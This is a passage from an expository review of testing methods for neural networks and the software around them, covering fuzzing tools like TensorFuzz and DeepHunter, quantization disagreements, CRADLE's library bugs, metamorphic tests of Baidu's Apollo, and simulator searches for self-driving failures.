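An accuracy test can easily miss such a fault. It may never run the faulty formula, because it needs only the label with the highest score and can find that by comparing 90 with 5. The inputs that trigger the fault may also be too rare. If they make up one in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. During training, though, a single NaN can make the average error of a whole batch NaN and then spread to the weights.

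### TensorFuzz

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The tool does not use gradients, unlike the attacks Goodfellow had earlier helped to invent.

It also replaces neuron coverage, which a few random digits can nearly max out. For each input x, the tool records a list a(x) of neuron outputs, often just those of the last layer or the one before it. The input counts as new coverage if

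$$\min_{c\in C}\|a(x)-a(c)\| > L ,$$

where C is the collection of inputs kept so far and L is a distance that the tester sets. Suppose L is 1 and the stored inputs gave two neurons the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 3). An input with outputs (2, 0.5) is only 0.5 away from the first, so it is not new. An input with outputs (2, 2) is at least 2 away from both, so it is. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore that input, because earlier inputs had already activated each neuron separately.

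The search repeats four steps:

1. The tool picks an input from its collection, preferring recent additions.
2. It adds random noise to the pixels. The tester can limit the total change from the seed.
3. It runs the network and saves the input as a failure if the result meets a condition that the tester chose, such as containing a NaN.
4. If the neuron outputs are new, it adds the input to the collection, so that later rounds can change it further.

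In the main experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a loss function deliberately written so that it could produce numerical errors. The network was 98% accurate, and no MNIST image caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that caused one in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

This is better evidence for coverage guidance than DeepXplore or DeepTest offered, because there is a random control and a NaN is indisputably an error. But Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether their random search also made further changes to inputs it had already altered. If it altered each seed only once, it stayed close to the seeds, while TensorFuzz could move much farther away by adding noise repeatedly. Comparing TensorFuzz with a search that chose at random which altered inputs to keep would show how much the coverage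 measure contributed.

Odena and Goodfellow also argue that gradient methods might not help, since there is no obvious way to measure how close an output is to NaN. That is true when the fault is unknown, but a tester who suspects an overflow could use the gradient to increase the largest score.

The researchers had planted this fault, but similar ones exist in published code. Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) used the tool to find broken error formulas in popular GitHub repositories, as they report in *TensorFuzz*, a later version of the paper. They combined the tool with property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that a function should always have and the computer searches for inputs that violate it.

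Another experiment in the 2018 paper tested what a network had learned rather than its arithmetic. The network wrote text in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and the researchers listed ten words it should not produce. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got it to write six of them, and random search got it to write one. Both methods also made it repeat words. The paper describes only one run of each method, so the difference in forbidden words could partly be luck.

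### Compressed copies of a network

Developers often compress a network before they put it on a phone or in a car. The most common method is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Going from 32 to 16 bits changes most weights by less than 0.1%, while an 8-bit format can represent only 256 different values. A tester can check the compressed network against the original by differential testing.

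Odena and Goodfellow's 16-bit digit network agreed with its 32-bit original on all 10,000 MNIST test pictures. TensorFuzz then changed each pixel by up to 0.4 and found disagreements for 70% of the starting pictures. Random search found none with the same number of changes. This limit is larger than the 0.25 used in the early gradient attacks on digits. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all pictures within the limit still clearly show one digit, but they don't report checking this with people.

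DeepHunter, the tool that Yan and colleagues later compared with PGD, produced similar results on larger networks. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) made three compressed copies of each of seven networks by reducing the precision of 1%, 50% or all of the weights to 16 bits. The pictures DeepHunter had generated to test the originals revealed differences between the originals and the copies in every case, while the seed pictures revealed none. Reducing all the weights sometimes caused fewer errors than reducing only some of them, so a developer can't assume that lighter compression is safer.

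The version of *DeepHunter* (2019) presented at a software-testing conference reports finding four times as many such errors as TensorFuzz did on the photograph classifier MobileNet, using coverage criteria that reward unusually high or low neuron outputs. DeepHunter also changes the pictures differently from TensorFuzz, so the factor of four doesn't measure the value of those criteria.

*DiffChaser* (2019), built for this problem, searches for inputs on which two versions of a network disagree. It treats both versions as black boxes, so it doesn't use neuron coverage. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) compared it with a newer tool, DFLARE, on 13 compressed networks.

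On average, DiffChaser succeeded for 86.3% of the seeds and DFLARE for all of them. For 500 seeds on one of the networks, DiffChaser needed 6.1 hours and about 2.4 million queries, while DFLARE needed 8.9 minutes and 73,320 queries. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* also shows that the effort depended on which layer the compression had thinned out, which could help a developer decide where to compress.

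### Whether the disagreements are more than boundary cases

A success rate of 100% is less alarming than it sounds. Let m(x) be the gap between the original network's two highest scores, and let e(x) be the amount by which compression changes that gap. The two labels swap places only if

$$m(x)+e(x)<0 .$$

If the original network scores a digit 8.00 for "4" and 7.99 for "9", a change of −0.02 in the gap is enough to switch the label. If the scores are 12 and 3, the gap has to shrink by more than 9, which rounding to 16 bits is very unlikely to do. A search that starts from a clear digit must therefore first alter it until it is almost at the boundary between two labels, which is most of what an adversarial attack does. Altering the digit slightly more would make both the original and the rounded copy mislabel it. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos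 Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats inputs that separate two networks as a special class of adversarial examples.

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compressed eight networks with Google's and Apple's standard tools. They ran ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar data through the original and compressed versions to see where the two disagreed, rather than searching for inputs that would make them disagree. For one classifier of small photographs, most disagreements were on inputs about which the network was uncertain. It was at least 80% confident on 110 of the 536 inputs that caused disagreements (21%), compared with 462 of 500 inputs that didn't (92%).

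However, Hu and colleagues found 238 disagreements in which the gap between the two highest confidences exceeded 95 percentage points. A slightly shifted boundary can't easily explain such large gaps. All 238 came from Google's 8-bit conversion, which suggests that the conversion sometimes changes the computation substantially.

Even boundary cases matter if real inputs often fall near the boundary. One digit network and its 8-bit copy disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary test digits, but on 542 when the digits had artificial fog. Accuracy in fog changed by only 0.78 percentage points, because the copy corrected some of the original's mistakes while making new ones. On unfamiliar wildlife photographs, another network and its 16-bit copy had the same accuracy but disagreed 216 times. Comparing answers one by one on a corruption benchmark reveals failures that don't show up in accuracy, and it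 requires no coverage measure or search. How to fix these failures is less clear, because when Hu and colleagues retrained networks on the disagreements, new disagreements replaced the old ones.

### CRADLE and the software underneath

*CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) tested the software libraries that carry out a network's calculations. It ran the same network, with the same weights, on different libraries through Keras, a programming interface that could pass the calculations to TensorFlow, Theano or CNTK. This is differential testing under much better conditions than DeepXplore had, because the answers should be identical apart from rounding.

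The method still has to separate rounding from bugs. For classifiers, CRADLE gives each library a score based on where it ranks the correct label:

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}2^{5-\text{rank}} & \text{if the label is in the top five}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CRADLE then takes the difference between two libraries' scores. For a photograph of a petri dish, TensorFlow ranked "petri dish" first, which scores 16. CNTK ranked "analog clock" first and did not include "petri dish" in its top five, which scores 0. The difference of 16 is the largest possible, and CRADLE flagged any difference of 8 or more.

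To locate the cause, the tool compares the libraries layer by layer and looks for where the difference suddenly grows. In this case, one run involved 781 calls to library functions, and the tool traced the error to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their variance v. CNTK divided by √v + ε instead of √(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.001 and v = 1, the two divisors differ by about 0.05%. With v = 0.0001, they are 0.011 and 0.033, so CNTK's result is about three times as large as it should be.

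Pham and colleagues ran 30 networks on 11 datasets and 15 versions of Keras. They found 361 inconsistencies, which the tool reduced to 104 distinct patterns. Seven bugs caused all of these, and another five caused crashes. Keras's own tests had caught none of the 12. Developers had fixed nine. Only three were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed two of those.

These failures are not adversarial examples, because nobody altered the pictures, and when there was an inconsistency, an average of 21.9% of the inputs in a dataset triggered it. Even faults this large could leave accuracy unchanged. A dog-breed classifier scored exactly 29.9% with both TensorFlow and the faulty CNTK code, although the two gave different answers. In another case, a faulty TensorFlow function labelled a picture of bananas correctly by accident, while the correct CNTK code labelled it a tennis ball. A tester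 who checked only against the true label would have blamed the wrong library.

### Later library tests

CRADLE could test only the functions that existing networks used. Later tools call library functions directly. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) collected valid calls from documentation, developers' tests and published networks, then altered them. Its tool, FreeFuzz, covered 1,158 functions and found 49 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 38 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown.

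Some reported bugs turn out to be intended behaviour. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023) tested how libraries compute derivatives, and developers rejected six of its reports. Three came from low-precision number formats, two from deliberate choices to keep calculations stable, and one from a point where the derivative doesn't exist.

Code coverage is useful for testing deep-learning libraries because they contain ordinary branches, though it is useless for judging what a network has learned. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) compared FlashFuzz, a tool guided by branch coverage, with three other tools, each time on the PyTorch functions that both tools supported. FlashFuzz found 17 crashes in the comparison with TitanFuzz, which found one, and five in each of the other two comparisons,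 where the other tool found none. But FlashFuzz also produced 2.5 to 1,271 times as many valid inputs in the same time, so speed may explain much of its lead.

Centaur, a tool from *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), checks for crashes and for differences between CPU and GPU results. It found 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 18 of which developers had confirmed when the paper was written. Seven of the 26 caused crashes. Developers rejected one report because the CPU and GPU used different numerical libraries, whose results normally differ slightly.

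### Whether ordinary software bugs count

The obvious objection is that these are ordinary programming mistakes. CNTK's implementation of batch normalization would have been wrong whatever the network had learned, and correcting it would not help a car recognise a white trailer under a bright sky. Finding such mistakes doesn't require a theory of neurons either. *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017), a blog post published a few months before DeepXplore, describes testing TensorFlow's code with a general-purpose fuzzer.

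The objection is right about what the library tests measure. The tests support the testers' practice of comparing programs, but not their claim that inactive neurons hide untested rules. But a wrong answer does the same harm to someone relying on the system whether it comes from the weights or from the code that runs them. The distinction does matter for repairs. A developer who saw only that a network had called a petri dish a clock might collect more photographs of petri dishes and retrain it, when the fix was to move one bracket in the library's code.

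Disagreements between compressed networks and their originals are harder to classify, because rounding changes the learned weights. The 542 disagreements on foggy digits depend on both the number format and how uncertain the original network was about those digits. A developer could reduce them by using more bits or by training a network that separates foggy digits more clearly.

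## Rare driving situations found by metamorphic and simulation-based tests

In a driving system, ordinary software prepares the sensor data for the neural networks and acts on their outputs, and the car's movement determines what the sensors record next. Tests that cover more of the system than the networks can therefore find failures that don't show up in any single image, such as braking too late for a pedestrian the system has already recognised. These failures come closest to the rare situations that DeepXplore was meant to find.

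### Random points in Apollo's laser data

In early 2018 the software-testing researchers Zhou and Sun tested how Baidu's self-driving system, Apollo, detects obstacles with LiDAR. This sensor sends out laser pulses and records a point wherever a pulse hits something. Apollo uses a map to find the area where the car can drive and filters out the points beyond it. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles such as cars and pedestrians.

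Zhou and Sun checked a metamorphic relation. Let A be one frame of laser data, A′ the same frame with some random points added outside the drivable area, and O the set of obstacles that Apollo detects. Then

$$O(A)\subseteq O(A').$$

For example, an insect 100 metres away should not make a pedestrian in front of the car disappear. In practice, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles, so they missed any case in which a real obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. For each amount of noise, they drew 1,000 random frames from a Baidu recording, each normally with more than 100,000 points.

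| Random points added | Frames in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding only ten points to the laser sensor data made Baidu's Apollo software miss a pedestrian. Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018, eight days before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Apollo's team replied on 19 March, "It might happen," and suggested training the network on altered data. Uber's car had the same type of laser sensor but different software, so the Apollo result isn't evidence about the cause of that crash.

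The added points made up at most about 1% of a frame, but no optimiser chose them. Dust or sensor noise could produce similar points, so they are a natural corruption rather than an adversarial example. The failure may also be partly an ordinary software fault, because a filter that removed all the added points would have given the network the same data as before. Running unchanged frames twice would show whether random variation between runs caused some of the 2.7%. The test also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have compensated when one was briefly lost.

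In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) exposed Apollo to unexpected situations and used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures. Six years after the report to Baidu, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) found a similar sensitivity in laser-based detection. It tested five detectors, including Apollo's, and reports that removing just two points could noticeably reduce performance.

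### Searching in a driving simulator

A driving simulator computes how a virtual car moves and what its camera would record. The tester describes a situation with a few numbers, such as the car's speed and where a pedestrian steps out, and the simulator runs it. An evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous situations, combines and alters them, and runs the new ones in the simulator.

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues used multi-objective search to test an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians when visibility is poor, in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016). Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues then tested an automatic emergency brake in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). Riccio and Tonella used their tool DeepJanus on a lane-keeping network in *Model-based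 Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020).

| | Pedestrian warning | Emergency brake | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search variables | Car speed; pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates | The same five, plus rain or snow, fog, visibility and road shape | Points that define the road's centre line |
| Target | Pedestrian close to the car and its main warning area; short time to collision | Collision above 30 km/h with a pedestrian the system had detected | Two similar roads, with the car leaving its lane on only one |
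| Budget | 150 minutes, 40 runs | 24 hours, 15 runs | 100 rounds with 12 pairs of roads, 10 runs |
| Comparison | Random search and plain evolutionary search | Plain evolutionary search | No other search on roads |

The simulator searches used physical measurements such as distance and speed. These measurements also avoid much of the oracle problem, because testers can recognize a failure such as hitting a pedestrian without labeling images. Neither these searches nor the Apollo test used neuron coverage or disagreement between networks.

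### What the searches found

Only the 2016 study compared guided search with random search. Each simulation took about two minutes, so about 75 fitted into the budget. From 30 minutes onwards, the guided search scored significantly better. However, the score measured how well each method covered short distances and short times to collision, which the warning system could not affect because the car and pedestrian moved at constant speeds. The result shows that the guided search found closer encounters, but not that it found more faults in the system.

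The 150 minutes also exclude about 33 hours of preparation. The version that beat random search used neural networks to predict simulation results and skip unpromising situations, and training the networks took 1,000 simulations at two minutes each. The search without predictions did not perform significantly worse than this version, so it might also have beaten random search, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not report that comparison.

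The better evidence for the tool is the scenarios it showed the engineers, in which the system either missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car or reacted just before a collision. An expert at the company confirmed that its manual tests had not included these scenarios.

For the emergency brake, the plain evolutionary search found 411 distinct critical scenarios over 15 runs. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues then added a decision tree to learn which ranges of the variables contain most of the failures, and concentrated the search there. This version found 731 scenarios, 78% more, with the same 24 hours per run. Without a random baseline, we can't tell how much better either search was than random search.

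One of the dangerous ranges combined a car driving faster than 36 km/h, a tight bend and a pedestrian walking slowly from a particular part of the roadside. On such bends, the pedestrian enters the camera's view late. The company's engineers thought a wider camera view or a second camera might help. The search also led to the discovery of an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output. The error had hidden some of the crashes, so early results showed no concentration of failures on bends.

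These failures differ from adversarial examples in more than the size of the change. In these failures, by definition, the emergency brake had already detected the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, so recognition hadn't failed. An attack that searches for wrong labels would miss them. But a collision isn't always a fault, since even a perfect system can't stop a car instantly. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues acknowledge that some of the collisions may have been physically unavoidable.

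### DeepJanus and the limit of a lane-keeping network

DeepJanus looks for the point at which a network starts to fail. It gives each road a score r, the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the lane's width and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. The score is negative if the car leaves the lane. For two similar roads a and b, the search minimises

$$f(a,b)=\begin{cases}r(a)\,r(b) & \text{if the product is positive}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

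Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide and the car strays at most 1.5 metres from the centre on road a and 2.3 metres on road b. The scores are 0.5 and −0.3. Their product is negative, so the pair gets the best possible result, −1. If the car left the lane on both roads, the product would be positive and the search would continue. A second objective keeps the two roads similar to each other but different from the pairs already found.

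Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of the same network. They counted a road as valid if its tightest bend met American design guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

| Training roads | Failing roads found | Valid roads among them |
|---|---|---|
| One wavy road | 229 | 56 (24%) |
| A richer set with 30 varied roads | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |

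The better network failed on only one valid road, which met the limit by about 11 centimetres. This is useful evidence that the network could handle properly designed bends, at least at low speed, in clear weather and without traffic. The weaker network's failures were real but unsurprising, because it had trained on only one kind of road. Random valid roads might have exposed them too.

The written guideline also made the tests much easier to check than generated pictures. But it covers only how tight the bends are, and a road can be unrealistic in other ways.

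### Whether picture tests predict failures of a moving car

DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad tested steering networks only on recorded frames. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of test with simulated driving. The study used Autumn and Chauffeur, which DeepRoad had also tested, and a third network, Komanda.

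They first checked whether simulated pictures were a fair substitute for real ones by matching 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real road that had similar steering angles. The average steering error on the simulated and real pictures differed by at most 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated pictures.

They then ran two tests in each of 90 random scenarios. In the picture test, the network received frames from a drive it didn't control and failed if its average steering error was 2.5° or more. In the driving test, the network steered the virtual car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane's centre.

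| Network | Passed both | Failed only the driving test | Failed only the picture test | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The picture test missed 150 of the 224 driving failures. In one case, the steering error was under 1° in every frame, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre, because small errors add up when a network's steering affects its later inputs.

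In the other direction, 74 of the 76 failed picture tests went with a failed driving test. But the networks failed 83% of all the driving tests, so a tester who always predicted failure would have been right almost as often.

The experiment's picture test used the average error over a whole drive, so it also doesn't show that one badly misread frame causes a crash. Ul Haq and colleagues based the 2.5° limit on a car travelling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, so heading 2.5° off course moves it about a metre to the side (22.5 × sin 2.5°). By the same rough calculation, the car travels only 0.42 metres during a single frame at 20 frames per second, so even a 25° error would move it about 18 centimetres to the side. DeepXplore's darkened frame, for which the network steered towards a guardrail, would therefore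 matter much more if the error lasted several seconds.

Picture tests take little computation, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which a picture test could replace a driving test. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. Their rules for predicting when the two tests would agree were at most 71% accurate.

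### Whether simulated failures recur on a real vehicle

A simulated drive may still be a poor guide to a real one. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with a simulated copy on the same 11-metre track. They trained three network designs separately for each car, and all six networks first drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The team then altered the camera images during 642 one-lap drives. It used 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, each at five strengths. It also used an adversarial attack that added one fixed pattern to the frames to push the steering left or right. A drive counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

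| Network | Corruptions, simulated car | Corruptions, real car | Attack, simulated car | Attack, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57 of 95 failed | 66 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The corruptions caused about as many failures on the real car as in simulation, but the real failures were more serious. The car left the track without recovering in 191 of 285 real drives, compared with 152 simulated ones. The adversarial attack caused fewer failures on the real car, 22 out of 36 compared with 32 in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real pictures disrupts the attack's pattern.

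Artificial fog, frost, snow and rain caused failures in 56 of 60 simulated drives and 53 of 60 real ones, so this type of failure can affect a moving vehicle as well as the score on a single picture. This supports the testers' view that natural corruptions deserve separate attention. But software added the weather to the camera's pictures, and the real car moved at no more than 5 km/h on a track without traffic. The separate training may explain some of the differences between the two cars. Each combination of settings had only one drive, so small differences in the counts mean little.

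The choice of simulator may matter too. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated the 2016 pedestrian search in a second simulator, and *SimFusion* (2026) tests driving systems with simulators of differing fidelity. Searching with several simulators together can find more valid failures.

### Unusual poses and generated traffic

The search for dangerous driving situations predates the work on adversarial examples. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues cite Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener's evolutionary tests of an automatic parking system (2004) and a brake assistant (2005). The later studies extended this method to systems that rely on cameras and, in DeepJanus's case, to a neural network that steers the car.

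Among these examples, software engineers were the first to search for dangerous traffic situations, and machine-learning methods for generating traffic followed. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists 2018 work on adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) lists a 2019 method that uses adversarial reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, to create situations where a driving program fails.

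The two approaches now overlap. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, cites a tool and a platform from 2025. The tool uses several learning agents to guide a search for safety violations. The platform creates adversarial situations for driving networks and lets each network's steering affect what happens next. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) examines testing practice through interviews at several companies.

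Machine-learning researchers also searched for unusual views of objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (November 2018), Alcorn and colleagues turned and moved three-dimensional models of familiar objects until a classifier misidentified them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this search can change an object's pose by any amount, and places it between adversarial robustness and the study of unfamiliar data. A bus lying on its side after a crash is a rare situation that a car should recognise. These tests used only still pictures, whereas the simulator searches tested what a car would do over time.
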